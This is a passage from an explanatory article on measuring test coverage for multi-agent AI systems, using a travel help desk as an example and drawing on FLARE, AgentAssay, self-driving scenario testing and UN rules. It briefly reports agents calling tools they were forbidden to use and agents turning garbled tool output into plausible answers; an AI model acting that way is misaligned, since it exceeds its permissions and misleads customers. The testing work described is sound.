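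The other three workflows reached only 19 of 35. One of them, an investment assistant, had 11 of the 20 misses in the whole experiment. Many of its listed "tools" were handoffs, which the test system couldn't call as tools. Like forbidden combinations of settings, such items are impossible to cover. An uncovered item may therefore mean that the path is hard to reach, the requests were poor or the inventory is wrong, and somebody has to check each case to find out which.

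### Why the figure for restricted tools reads the other way round

For allowed tools and delegations, a high figure means the tests reached much of the system. For restricted tools, the best result would have been zero, because each of the 23 observed items is a case where an agent tried to call a tool it was not supposed to use.

The absence of such a call doesn't show that anyone tested a restriction. A customer's question about baggage, for example, gives the booking specialist no reason to try to issue a refund. Kahani and Bagherzadeh's definition therefore requires explicit evidence, such as a logged refusal, a call blocked by the harness or an attempted call. The travel company could have a customer tell the booking specialist to cancel a ticket and refund it immediately. If the log shows that the specialist refused or passed the request on, the restriction counts as probed.

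The experiment, however, counted only attempted calls. For the remaining 225 items, some agents may have received a request that gave them a reason to violate the restriction and still complied with it, while others may never have received such a request. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many restrictions the tests probed.

Even the count of violations may be too low. The reported count for the airline help desk is zero out of four. But in a test meant to make the seat agent call the FAQ look-up, the triage agent called it instead, which the rules also forbid. The general formula counts an item if any test exercises it, so the result should be one out of four.

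How much a violation matters depends on the harness. A model can normally call only the tools that the harness provides, so the test system apparently included dummy versions of the forbidden tools. If the travel company's harness never gives the booking specialist the refund tool, this violation cannot happen in the real product. The test is more informative when only an instruction in the prompt forbids the call.

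Restrictions can also far outnumber the other items. In all ten workflows, the restrictions are all the disallowed agent-tool pairs. The largest workflow has 12 agents and 12 tools, and 132 of its 167 items are restrictions. A single percentage for that workflow would mostly reflect the restrictions, and a system whose agents never misbehaved would score badly.

A test can cover an item even when the agent does its job badly. In another test, the airline's tools returned garbled data. The agents sometimes turned it into a plausible answer, and the test still passed. Its oracle checked only that the agent had called the tool and given a substantial reply, and that the run hadn't crashed or shown the customer a raw error message.

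### FLARE's inventory of paths and behaviours

FLARE, the testing tool by Hui and colleagues, counts whole paths and adds an oracle that looks at content. A language model reads the program's source code and writes a specification of what each agent should do. It also writes the inventory, which has two parts:

- Coverage between agents is the share of all legal sequences of agents that occurred. The video program from earlier has one legal sequence if its agents speak in a fixed order. It has two if they speak freely, because the voice actor and the graphic designer can swap places.
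- Coverage within agents is the share of listed behaviours that occurred, such as generating the video. A language model reads the logs and decides which behaviours it can find.

FLARE then runs the program many times. Between runs it may change one agent's model or temperature, or the order in which the agents start, and it favours the kinds of change that have raised coverage before. This technique, called coverage-guided fuzzing, is common for ordinary software. But FLARE's coverage figure combines runs from several configurations, so a path that occurred only after FLARE changed an agent's model counts as covered, although customers who use the default configuration may never trigger it.

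Hui and colleagues compared FLARE with three existing testing tools on 16 small open-source programs, which had between 80 and 550 lines of code:

| Measure | FLARE | Best result of another tool |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage between agents | 96.9% | 87.4% |
| Coverage within agents | 91.1% | 90.1% |
| Crashes found | 5 | 6 |
| Other failures found | 56 | the tools could not detect any |

The two coverage figures in the last column come from different tools. FLARE's coverage within agents differs little from that of the best other tool because the inventory includes three kinds of misbehaviour besides each agent's proper tasks: saying nothing for several turns, carrying on pointlessly after the work is done and drifting away from the assigned job. Without these, both FLARE and LLM-Fuzzer, the tool with 90.1%, reached 100% coverage for all 16 programs. The missing nine or ten percentage points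 are misbehaviour that did not occur. As with restricted tools, agents that always behave well could never reach 100%.

The paper's abstract reports 56 failures specific to multi-agent systems, but its introduction reports 61 such failures and five crashes. The detailed results list 25 failures in carrying out tasks, 16 in calling tools, 11 in ending the run and four in the order of agents. These add up to 56, and the five crashes bring the total to 61, so the introduction seems to count the crashes twice.

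### Did coverage or the oracle find the failures?

FLARE found 61 failures and the other tools found between two and six. The comparison doesn't show that FLARE's higher coverage caused this difference, because the other tools could recognise only crashes. In one program, an agent analysed property prices in Milan when the user had asked about Rome. The other tools would have counted that run as a success. FLARE could detect the error because it used one agent to compare the log with the specification and another to review the first agent's findings.

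Crashes are the only failures that all the tools could detect, and FLARE had no advantage in finding them. It found five, while LLM-Fuzzer found six despite lower coverage on both measures. The sixth came from an attack that overfilled the model's context, which FLARE does not attempt. These numbers are too small to tell which tool is better at finding crashes, but FLARE's higher coverage clearly didn't lead it to find many more.

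A second experiment points even more strongly to the oracle. Hui and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1, the model that does FLARE's reading and judging, with Gemini 3 Pro. Coverage fell from 96.9% to 90.6% between agents and from 91.4% to 81.6% within agents, but the number of failures other than crashes rose from 56 to 67, which they attribute to Gemini's better reasoning. (The abstract gives 91.1% instead of 91.4%, which looks like a slip, since the first experiment's results for the 16 programs average 91.4%.)

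This is still weak evidence about coverage. The same model writes the inventory, so a more thorough model may lower its own score by listing more behaviours. Some of the additional failures could also be false alarms, since language models both reported and reviewed them. People who checked the specifications found 61 of 64 parts correct with GPT-4.1 and 63 with Gemini, which suggests that the oracle applies a sound standard but not that each verdict is correct.

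A fairer comparison would apply FLARE's oracle to the logs from the other tools' tests. If the oracle found nearly as many failures there, the extra coverage would have contributed little. Until someone does this, the travel company has more reason to improve its oracle than to cover the last few paths. It could start with conversations it has already logged, which would require no new test runs.

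### Five coverage measures for one agent

*AgentAssay* mainly tests statistically whether an agent has got worse after a change, but it also defines five coverage measures. The simplest is tool coverage, the share of available tools that the agent called at least once. Model coverage, described earlier, depends on which configurations are tested, so it would stay at 25% for the travel company however thoroughly the tests explored any one of them.

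Boundary coverage is the share of extreme input values (the smallest and largest that each tool accepts) that occurred in at least one call. Extreme values are a common source of faults. The refund function from earlier goes wrong when the ticket price is low and the cancellation fee is high, so a test with the lowest possible price would have a good chance of exposing the fault. With agents, the model chooses the tool's inputs, so the tester has to create a booking and a request that lead the model to send the extreme value, then check the log to confirm that it did.

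Path coverage is the number of different sequences of actions and tool calls seen so far, divided by an estimate of how many exist. The estimate comes from ecology, where researchers use it to guess how many species they have not yet seen. If the tests have found $d$ different paths, $f_1$ of them exactly once and $f_2$ exactly twice, the estimated total is

$$d+\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}.$$

Suppose the travel company has seen 20 paths, eight of them once and four twice. The estimated total is 20 + 64/8 = 28, so coverage is 71%. If the next run follows an entirely new path, the estimate rises to 21 + 81/8, or about 31, and coverage falls to 67% even though the tests have improved. *AgentAssay* acknowledges this and shows that the effect fades as the tests find more paths. A company that requires the figure to rise with every release could still miss that target after improving its tests.

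The definition of a path also leaves out which agent acted. If the coordinator looks up a booking itself in one run and the refund specialist looks it up in another, the two runs can count as the same path. The paper treats testing multi-agent systems as an open problem, and none of the five measures counts delegations.

The last measure is state coverage. A state combines the agent's position in its workflow with the information it has gathered, and since conversations can vary endlessly, the method first groups similar states together. If the tests have reached $n$ groups, coverage is

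$$1-e^{-n/\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of groups that the tester expects to exist. This formula has an odd consequence. When the tests have reached exactly the expected number, coverage is only 63%, and a figure of 95% requires three times as many. The tester also chooses $\lambda$. Fifty groups give 63% if the tester expected 50, but 92% if the tester expected 20.

*AgentAssay* states that higher coverage scores reliably go with more faults found. It refers to its experiments for confirmation, but those report the number of words the models produced, the cost and the response times. In the later comparison of testing methods, every agent passed every test, so the results can't show whether coverage predicts failures. Experiments with deliberately worsened agents are still to come.

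### How one combined number hides a gap

*AgentAssay* combines the five figures into the geometric mean described earlier. Two invented profiles for the travel company show that this mean does little to guard against a gap in coverage. Both assume four supported models and three tools, each tool with a smallest and a largest input value.

| Measure | Profile 1 | Profile 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 100% (3 of 3) | 100% (3 of 3) |
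| Paths | 70% | 100% |
| States | 75% | 98% |
| Boundaries | 83% (5 of 6) | 33% (2 of 6) |
| Models | 75% (3 of 4) | 100% (4 of 4) |
| Geometric mean | 80% | 80% |

Profiles 1 and 2 both score 80%. In profile 1, the tests are reasonably good everywhere but leave out one model. In profile 2, the tests use extreme values only for the look-up tool, which can't change anything. No test made the smallest or largest refund, so a fault like the negative refund could easily have gone undetected.

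The mean also steers effort towards whichever figure is easiest to raise. Doubling any one of the five figures raises the mean by the same 15%, so testing two models instead of one counts as much as testing four boundaries instead of two. If refunding the wrong amount is the company's most expensive mistake, the mean gives it no reason to test refunds first.

*AgentAssay* lets teams weight the measures differently, which could correct this but also makes the number easier to manipulate. If the company gives boundaries a weight of 5% and divides the rest equally among the other four measures, profile 2, the one with the untested refunds, rises to 94% while profile 1 stays at about 79%.

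The method decides what to test next by comparing each of the five measures with its own target, not by using the combined number. It then generates tests for the measure that is furthest behind. With equal targets, that would be paths for profile 1 and boundaries for profile 2.

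## What does scenario testing of self-driving cars offer, and where does the comparison fail?

The inventories for a single configuration cover only parts of the system, namely its code, permissions, delegations and behaviours. A tester could cover every item without asking what customers will bring to the help desk. Developers of self-driving cars have worked for about a decade on the similar question of what situations a car will meet. They start from a written statement of where the car should work and break it down into situations that a tester can stage.

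### Why the industry stopped counting kilometres

Showing that a self-driving car is safer than a human driver by counting accidents would take billions of test kilometres, because serious accidents are so rare. Wachenfeld and Winner described this obstacle in 2016 and called it the approval trap. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) describes how the PEGASUS research project shifted from accumulating test distance to testing scenarios. The PEGASUS method divides the car's surroundings into six layers, from the shape of the road to the weather, and tests selected situations in simulation, on closed tracks and in traffic.

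Long drives are also repetitive. In one set of German motorway recordings, following another vehicle at a steady speed makes up 43% of scenarios, while merging into an occupied lane makes up 0.3%. A company that measures its testing by the number of conversations has the same problem, because its help desk may answer thousands of baggage questions before anyone disputes a refund.

Driving long distances on public roads has the advantage of exposing a car to situations in proportion to how common they are, so the faults it reveals tend to be the ones that will recur most often. It can also expose the car to situations that nobody listed. According to testing guidance from the University of York, simulation can show that a car copes with known causes of trouble, but simulation is weaker evidence about unknown ones, so some tests with real vehicles will always be necessary.

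### The operating domain and a car that cuts in

The operating domain is the set of conditions under which a system should work. The car industry calls it the operational design domain, or ODD, and describes it by road type, weather, time of day and traffic. A self-driving system for motorways might have a domain of divided motorways without ice, by day or night, at up to 130 km/h. When the car leaves that domain, the system must hand over control or stop the car safely.

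The conditions a car meets in use may differ from those its designers wrote down. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) leaves open how to measure that difference, but its coverage formulas are the most useful part of this field for the travel company.

Testers get from a domain to a runnable test in four steps. Here they are for a car that cuts in, with illustrative numbers:

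| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | a description in plain words | A car from the next lane moves in front of the automated car. |
| Abstract | the same events in formal terms, without numbers | Car B starts in the lane beside car A, enters A's lane and ends up ahead of A. A keeps its lane. |
| Logical | the quantities that can vary, with ranges | A drives at 80–130 km/h and B at 60–130 km/h. The gap is 5–60 m, and the lane change takes 2–6 s. |
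| Concrete | one value for each quantity | 120 km/h, 95 km/h, 18 m, 3 s |

Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer proposed the functional, logical and concrete levels in 2018. Later work added the abstract level, which lets software check a description before anyone chooses numbers. In the concrete scenario, A closes on B at 25 km/h, or 6.9 metres per second, so it has about 2.6 seconds to react before hitting B.

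The ranges in the logical scenario contain infinitely many concrete scenarios, so the share tested would always be practically zero. De Gelder and colleagues adopt a rule, proposed by Alexander and colleagues in 2015, that a coverage measure should give a percentage and that 100% should be achievable in practice. Dividing each range into bands is one way to satisfy it. With four bands for each of the four quantities, the cut-in has 256 combinations, and 16 well-chosen ones include every pair of bands from any two quantities. Mühlenstädt and Bause report that coverage arguments in the industry usually consider one factor at a time, or combinations of two or three at most, about the same level as one-way to three-way coverage of settings.

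### Counting tags within scenario categories

De Gelder and colleagues avoid numeric ranges by counting categories of scenario, such as "cut-in", and tags, which are details such as "truck" that come from the description of the domain. Imagine a table with a row for every tag and a column for every category. Tag-based coverage measures how full its cells are:

$$\text{Tag-based coverage}=\frac{1}{ab}\sum_{i=1}^{a}\sum_{j=1}^{b}\frac{\min(N_{ij},\,n)}{n}$$

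Here $a$ is the number of tags and $b$ the number of categories, so the table has $ab$ cells. $N_{ij}$ is the number of recorded scenarios in category $j$ that have tag $i$, and $n$ is the number the tester wants in every cell. The minimum caps each cell's count at $n$, so a crowded cell can't make up for an empty one. Each fraction shows how full one cell is, and coverage is the average over all cells.

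Four cells from the motorway data show the effect:

| Tag | Following a vehicle at steady speed | Merging into an occupied lane |
|---|---|---|
| Truck nearby | 81,475 | 734 |
| Another vehicle changes lane to the left | 6,771 | 13 |

With $n=10$, all four cells are full and coverage is 100%. With $n=100$, the 81,475 scenarios with a truck count as only 100. The four cells contribute 100, 100, 100 and 13, so coverage is 313 out of 400, or 78%.

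The full data set covers more than 40,000 km of driving, which drones filmed at six places on German motorways. The researchers treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the automated car and extracted 237,497 scenarios in ten categories. Combining the ten categories with 18 tags gives a table of 180 cells. Every cell holds at least ten scenarios, so coverage for $n=10$ is 100%. For $n=100$, coverage calculated from the published counts is 96.6%, because nine cells hold fewer than 100 scenarios. The lowest count is 12, for scenarios in which the automated car changes lane with a vehicle behind it while another vehicle moves to the right.

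Some cells may stay empty however long anyone drives. For example, a cut-in is very unlikely on a road with one lane. These empty cells lower the coverage figure, as forbidden combinations of settings do. The figure also describes a library of recorded situations, which testers can later use to build tests. No automated car took part, so even 100% coverage is no evidence that one would handle those situations.

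### How one vague category fills the gap

Tag-based coverage takes the list of categories for granted. To check the list itself, de Gelder and colleagues turn the question round and ask how much of the recorded driving belongs to any category. If $\mathcal T$ is the set of time instants in the data and $M(t)$ the number of scenarios under way at instant $t$, time-based coverage is

$$\mathrm{Coverage}_{T}(n)=\frac{1}{n\,|\mathcal T|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal T}\min\bigl(n,\,M(t)\bigr).$$

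With $n=1$, this is the share of instants that fall within at least one scenario. For the ten motorway categories, it was about 75%. The rest of the time, either no vehicle near the car under study (the "ego vehicle") fitted any of the descriptions, or there was no other vehicle. The researchers note that adding one category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", would bring coverage to 100%.

That category is legitimate, since a car with a clear lane ahead still has to choose its speed. But it labels a quarter of the driving and would count an empty road and a road with a lorry keeping level in the next lane as the same situation. De Gelder and colleagues point out that two even broader categories, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, are enough to reach 100% coverage on any data.

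The travel company raised its pair coverage earlier by shortening its list, when it merged four models into two vendors. Time-based coverage rises when the list gets longer, because the denominator is the recorded time. Changing the list to raise one kind of measure can therefore lower the other. For example, adding the tag "no leading vehicle" would add 18 cells to the tag table, and the cell that pairs it with "vehicle in front in the same lane" would stay empty by definition. Tag-based coverage for $n=10$ would fall from 100% to 99.5% at best.

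A single category called "driving on a motorway" would still score 100% on both measures for these recordings. The paper also measures the share of nearby vehicles that play a main part in at least one scenario, which a vague category with no main participants would not raise. That share was 100% for vehicles in the same lane and within ten metres ahead, but it dropped substantially once the researchers included neighbouring lanes or vehicles behind the car.

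The travel company can apply the same checks to its logs. It can label each customer message with the scenarios it belongs to, then read the unlabeled messages, which are the requests nobody thought of. Adding an "other request" category would label these messages too, bringing coverage to 100% and removing the reason to read them. The company can also check whether every tool call in the logs belongs to a listed scenario, as de Gelder and colleagues did for vehicles.

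### Labelling scenes by machine

All of these counts depend on correct labels. If the labelling software records a cut-in that never happened, measured coverage goes up. Labelling by hand is more careful but slow. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) reports that it takes 10 to 15 minutes for a scene of about ten seconds.

The researchers used 90,000 scenes from Nuro's self-driving fleet and a list of 68 types of conflict, such as a vehicle turning across another's path. The list comes from a large American study of human drivers. A largely automated tool labelled 10,000 of the scenes, and the researchers used most of these to train a 12-billion-parameter model that takes images and text as input. That model labelled the remaining 80,000 scenes, and the researchers trained SCOUT, a much smaller model, on them. SCOUT uses the numerical summary of the sensor data that the car already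 computes, rather than the video.

| Labelling method | Time per scene | Time for 90,000 scenes | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 10–15 min | 15,000–22,500 hours | not measured |
| Large model | 69.4 s | 72 days | 0.84 |
| SCOUT | 7.3 s | under 8 days | 0.80 |

The F1 score combines the share of reported conflicts that are real with the share of real conflicts that the model reports. A perfect score is 1. The paper calls its reference labels human, but the automated tool made most of them, so the score partly measures how well the model agrees with the tool.

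SCOUT was weakest on conflicts with turning vehicles, where about 21% of the conflicts it reported were false. If a coverage rule requires only one example per cell, a single false label can fill a cell that has no real examples. Requiring five or ten examples makes this less likely, though a model that repeats the same mistake can still fill the cell. The travel company would face the same risk if a language model labelled its conversations. It should have people check the labels in the cells with the fewest examples, which is far less work than checking them all.

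### Comparing simulated traffic with real traffic

Mühlenstädt and Bause represent each moment in traffic as a graph, with a node for every road user and links showing who follows whom, who drives alongside whom and who comes the other way. They drew 18 small graphs by hand for typical situations with two to five vehicles, then had a program search for these patterns in 17,000 real scenes from six American cities and 2,050 scenes from the simulator CARLA. Together, the patterns included 62% of the road users.

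The comparison between the two sets is more useful than the total:

| Pattern | Real scenes | Simulated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle follows another | 31.8% | 42.3% |
| Oncoming traffic at an intersection, three vehicles | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Vehicle ahead leaves the lane at an intersection | 8.2% | 0.3% |

The simulator produced too much simple traffic and too little complicated traffic. Some combinations of patterns were also too rare. Following combined with overtaking occurred in 15.2% of real scenes but 1.8% of simulated ones. Overtaking isn't listed by that name among the 18 patterns, so it is unclear exactly what these figures cover. Some speeds were too rare even within patterns that were common in both sets. In scenes with a vehicle ahead and another alongside, the simulator had far too few neighbouring vehicles travelling at 12 to 15 metres per second.

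Part of this comes from the researchers' script, which created the simulated traffic largely at random. The method is still useful because it compares test data with a real-world reference and shows which situations the tests lack. Judged by a list of 18 patterns, the simulator would have covered the departing vehicle after a handful of scenes.

The studies by de Gelder, Yildiz, Mühlenstädt and their colleagues all measure what is in a data set, but none checks whether more coverage leads to fewer crashes. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) makes the broader criticism that research on testing self-driving cars is fragmented, and questions how much it tells us about their safety.

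### What the UN rules require

On 24 June 2026, the vehicle forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two texts, each for a different group of countries. Under Global Technical Regulation No. 26, each country decides how to bring the rules into its own law. A country that can't do so must tell the forum why, according to *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) by NHTSA, the American road safety agency. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to an older agreement, under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals.

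Regulation No. 185 isn't in force yet. The official notice by the United Nations (2026) is dated 30 July and gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027.

Both texts centre on a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough in its operating domain. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) lists virtual, track and real-road tests as the sources of that evidence, and requires monitoring after the vehicles go on sale. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* adds that manufacturers need an audited safety management system, meaning that outsiders check how the company handles risk throughout the system's life.

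Regulation No. 185 explicitly addresses coverage of the operational design domain (ODD). Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a commentary by a company that sells coverage software, quotes the relevant paragraphs. The manufacturer must explain how it selects scenarios to give "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries" and which methods, metrics and targets it uses. Scenarios must include normal driving, critical situations and failures of the system's own parts. Assessors look at the combined coverage of all three kinds of test, so track tests can fill a gap in the simulations. An annex allows coverage to count both the scenarios tested and the abilities the car shows in them.

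None of the quoted paragraphs sets a coverage percentage. Foretellix calls reasonable coverage a pass/fail criterion, but in the session reports accompanying UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explains that the rules rely less on strict pass/fail criteria than on the safety case, safety management and monitoring. These accounts are compatible if an assessor can reject a safety case for poor coverage without a fixed threshold. The manufacturer would then have to defend its own choice of metric and target. De Gelder and colleagues similarly leave the right value of $n$ open.

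A company's own target is more useful if someone else examines it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and Consumer Reports (2026) warned in its comments on the draft that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" there. It also asked for the distance driven to be reported alongside crashes, because crash counts mean little without it. Assessors can also run their own confirmatory tests. According to the European Commission's *ADS* (2026), a proposal to clarify the draft, they may choose scenarios from the operating domain and from the claims in the safety case. The travel company could do something similar with little effort by having a colleague who didn't write the tests pick a few scenarios from its stated domain.

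### An operating domain for the travel company

A short operating domain for the help desk could look like this:

| Condition | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | flight information, bookings, changes, refunds, complaints | visas, medical questions, legal claims |
| Bookings | up to nine passengers | larger groups |
| Refunds | up to 1,000 euros | larger sums |
| Language and channel | written English | other languages, phone calls |
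| Tools | reply within ten seconds | slower replies, outages |
| Customers | anyone who writes, honest or not | nobody |

Outside the domain, the system should change nothing and pass the conversation to an employee, the equivalent of a self-driving car's safe stop. Cases at the edges of the domain should also be tested, such as a refund of 1,001 euros or a customer who switches to Spanish halfway through. A narrower configuration shrinks the domain. If a deployer has enabled only the booking role, refunds and complaints belong in the right-hand column.

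The last row has no counterpart in a carmaker's domain. A carmaker can exclude ice by programming the car not to drive when it detects any, but the company can't exclude dishonest customers because it usually has no way to recognise them in advance.

One functional scenario in this domain is that a customer asks to change a booking that belongs to someone else. The abstract version makes the roles explicit. Customer A has logged in, so A's identity is not in doubt, and asks for a change to a booking that B owns. The company's rule is that only B or a person with B's current permission may change it. The logical scenario adds the ranges:

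| What varies | Range |
|---|---|
| A's relation to B | partner; former partner; adult child; assistant at B's employer |
| B's permission | current; withdrawn; never given |
| Change requested | seat; date; passenger name; cancellation with refund |
| Appeals to urgency or sympathy | 0 to 5, in bands of none, one or two, and three to five |
| Time to departure | 2 hours to 300 days, in bands of under two days and two days or more |

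That makes 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 288 combinations, and 16 concrete scenarios can include every pair of values. The company could reuse its array of 16 configurations by replacing the two model settings with relation and change, and three of the other columns with permission, appeals and time.

Here are three of the concrete scenarios, for a configuration with refund tools:

| Customer and request | Circumstances | Acceptable result |
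|---|---|---|
| B's partner wants an aisle seat | Permission is current, departure is in 30 days, and A makes no appeal. | The database shows the new seat. |
| B's former partner wants to cancel and get a refund | B withdrew permission last week, departure is in five days, and A appeals once. | The booking and the payment account are unchanged, and A learns nothing about B's trip. |
| An assistant at B's employer wants a later flight | B never gave permission, departure is in three hours, and A appeals four times. | The booking is unchanged, and an employee takes over. |

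Without the partner's request, a system that refuses everyone would pass. The former partner's case is most interesting when memory is on, because the harness may have stored a note last month that this customer can change B's bookings. The agents then have to check the current permission instead of trusting the note. A pairwise array of settings would include "memory on" many times without creating a conflict between a stored note and a current permission.

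### Where the comparison fails

Physics limits what can happen on a road. Car B can't appear from nowhere, and its speed and distance change smoothly. If car A brakes in time at gaps of 18 and 22 metres, it will probably do so at 20, so one concrete scenario is decent evidence about similar ones. Messages don't vary smoothly like this. Two appeals to urgency may state the same facts in different words, yet earlier experiments found that rewording a question or a prompt can reverse what a model does. The company therefore needs to test several wordings for each combination, and even those are only a sample.

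Customers also adapt to the system. Other drivers react to an automated car, but few try to make it fail. A customer whose refund is refused can start a new chat, try another story and share the one that worked. A scenario that was rare in last month's logs can become common within days, so the company should keep scenarios with a high potential loss on its list even if they don't appear in the logs. Tools can change just as quickly, while a road usually keeps its shape for years. If the company raises the refund limit, for example, the test at 1,001 euros no longer checks what happens just above the limit.

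The car industry is closer than help desks to an agreed scenario catalogue, but it has not finished one. It has ISO 34504, a standard list of tags for scenarios, and ISO 34505, a standard for evaluating them. BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems* includes coverage of the operational domain in the scope of ISO 34505. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, reports that a UN working party set up a task force on exchanging scenario information only in September 2026. Help desks have no equivalent standards, so two travel companies that both report 90% scenario coverage may have used lists with nothing in common.

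Cars are also becoming more like agents. GlobalAutoRegs lists a Japanese proposal from October 2026 on cars in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. The proposal raises concerns about reproducing such a car's behaviour and finding the cause of an accident, and developers face similar problems when they debug agents.

### What is easier with agents

A car has to infer from its sensors what happened around it, which is why Yildiz and colleagues needed a chain of models to label ten seconds of driving. The harness can record every message, delegation and tool call exactly, and the database shows whether the former partner's request changed the booking. Only the customer's situation and intentions need interpretation.

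Tests are also much quicker to repeat. At two minutes a run, all 288 combinations take less than ten hours in one configuration. Running the 16 chosen scenarios in all 16 configurations of the array takes 256 runs, or about eight and a half hours. One run of each is still weak evidence, but the company can repeat them more times than would be practical on a test track.

A driving simulator has to imitate the road and the sensors, but a help desk's test system can be almost identical to the product, with the same harness, models and tools and a copy of the database. The main thing left to imitate is the customer, and a language model often plays that part. Like CARLA's traffic, these simulated customers may well be simple, making one clear request per conversation with few complications. The company can check this by comparing its test conversations with its logs. If a fifth of real customers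 make a second request, such as a seat change after a baggage question, and hardly any simulated ones do, the tests are missing the handoffs that follow.

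## How many runs are needed, and what does full coverage say about the chance of failure?

For ordinary software, a covering array that includes each pair of values once is usually enough, because a fault that depends on a pair causes the same failure whenever the pair occurs. *Overview of Covering Arrays* (2026), in the manual for the statistics program JMP, says the arrays are typically used when a run either succeeds or fails and repeating it is wasteful because the result will be identical.

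Agents don't meet this condition. Suppose that coordinator B drops the booking number in 10% of the conversations it passes to specialist C. Only configuration 7 in the travel company's array contains that pair of models. A single run of that configuration will miss the failure nine times out of ten, and the pair will still count as covered.

### Twenty-nine runs per configuration

If the runs are independent, the chance that $n$ of them all miss a failure with rate $p$ is $(1-p)^n$. For a 10% failure rate, this is 35% after ten runs and first drops below 5% at 29 runs. In general, a tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once needs

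$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

| Failure rate | Runs per configuration | Runs for 16 configurations | Runs for 48 configurations | Machine time for 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 80 | 240 | 3 hours |
| 10% | 29 | 464 | 1,392 | 15 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 944 | 2,832 | 31 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 4,784 | 14,352 | 7 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 47,920 | 143,760 | 67 days |

These numbers are for a single customer request. Covering the 16 booking-change scenarios from the previous section raises the total from 464 runs to 7,424, which would take about ten days.

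If a faulty configuration fails in 10% of runs, 29 runs give a 95% chance of catching the fault. If all 16 configurations had separate faults with that failure rate, 29 runs of each would give only a 46% chance of catching every fault. Raising that chance to 95% takes 55 runs per configuration, or 880 in total.

The repeated runs can use different configurations. If a failure depends only on the two models, 29 runs with those models have the same chance of revealing it whatever the other six settings are. The company could therefore replace 16 configurations run 29 times each with 464 different configurations, 29 for each pair of models. Choosing the other settings at random would also cover practically all of the 1,457 allowed triples. This would follow Chandrasekaran and colleagues' suggestion that arrays for language models contain each combination more than once, without adding runs.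 However, the company would learn little about any single configuration, so it would still need to repeat the ones that fail.

### What a series of successes proves

The same calculation, turned round, gives a limit on the failure rate when no run has failed. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Any rate that makes this chance smaller than 5% is hard to reconcile with the result. The highest rate that remains plausible is

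$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

One successful run rules out only failure rates above 95%. Ten successful runs rule out rates above 26%, 29 rule out rates above 9.8%, and a thousand rule out rates above 0.3%. From about 30 runs, $3/n$ approximates this limit well, where $n$ is the number of runs.

One failure in 29 runs raises the upper limit from 9.8% to about 15%. The company would then need a total of 46 runs, with no more than one failure, to get the limit back below 10%.

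Pooling also makes the limit apply to the average failure rate rather than to each configuration's rate. If all 464 runs succeed, the average over the 16 configurations is below 0.64%. But one configuration could still fail 9.8% of the time for the deployers who use it, since that would raise the average by only 0.61 points.

All of this assumes that the runs are independent and that the failure rate stays the same. *AgentAssay* points out that some providers store replies to identical requests and send them again, so 29 runs may provide little more information than one. A provider may also update the model during the test, which could change the failure rate. If the oracle misses half of the failures, a 10% failure rate looks like 5%, and the tester needs 59 runs instead of 29.

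Testing alone can't establish very low failure rates. Sifakis (2026) notes in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that safety-critical systems must meet failure rates of around 10⁻⁸ per hour, and that AI components alone can't currently guarantee this. By the formula above, demonstrating that rate through testing would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years.

### Pass, fail or inconclusive

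Most companies will accept some failures, so they need to know whether the success rate meets a threshold. *AgentAssay* checks this with a confidence interval, a range of success rates that fit the observed runs. The verdict is "pass" if the whole interval lies at or above the threshold, "fail" if the whole interval lies below it, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

In the paper's example, the threshold is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its runs:

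| Runs | Successes | Lower end of the interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 79% | inconclusive |
| 100 | 90 | 83% | inconclusive |
| 200 | 180 | 85% | pass |

An ordinary test report would show a score of 90% in all three rows. The third verdict shows that the first two scores are based on too few runs, which is probably the most useful part of the method. An agent that never fails needs fewer runs, passing an 85% threshold after 22 and a 90% threshold after 35.

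With many tests, some verdicts will be wrong by chance. If each of 16 configurations has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 56%. *AgentAssay* therefore applies a standard correction that requires stronger evidence when there are more tests. This limits false alarms, but confirming real failures then takes more runs.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

A tester who gets an inconclusive result will be tempted to keep adding runs and recalculating the interval until the system passes. Each recalculation gives the system another chance to pass by luck, so the error rate rises above 5%. Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, avoids this problem because its error limits account for a check after every run.

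*AgentAssay* uses the test to compare two possible success rates, such as 90% and 80%. The score starts at zero, and each success adds $\ln(0.8/0.9)=-0.118$ while each failure adds $\ln(0.2/0.1)=0.693$, so one failure cancels about six successes. With a 5% limit on false alarms and a 10% limit on missed problems, the agent passes if the score falls to −2.25 and fails if it rises to 2.89. An agent can therefore pass after 20 straight successes or fail after five straight failures.

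For this example, the paper gives about 109 runs for a test with a fixed number of runs. For the sequential test, it gives an average of 52 runs if the agent is good and 34 if it is bad. However, the paper's own formulas yield about 190 runs for the fixed test and an average of 54 for the sequential test in both cases. The fixed-test formula is suited to comparing two versions of an agent. The standard formula for testing one version gives about 102 runs, so the sequential test saves roughly half of them.

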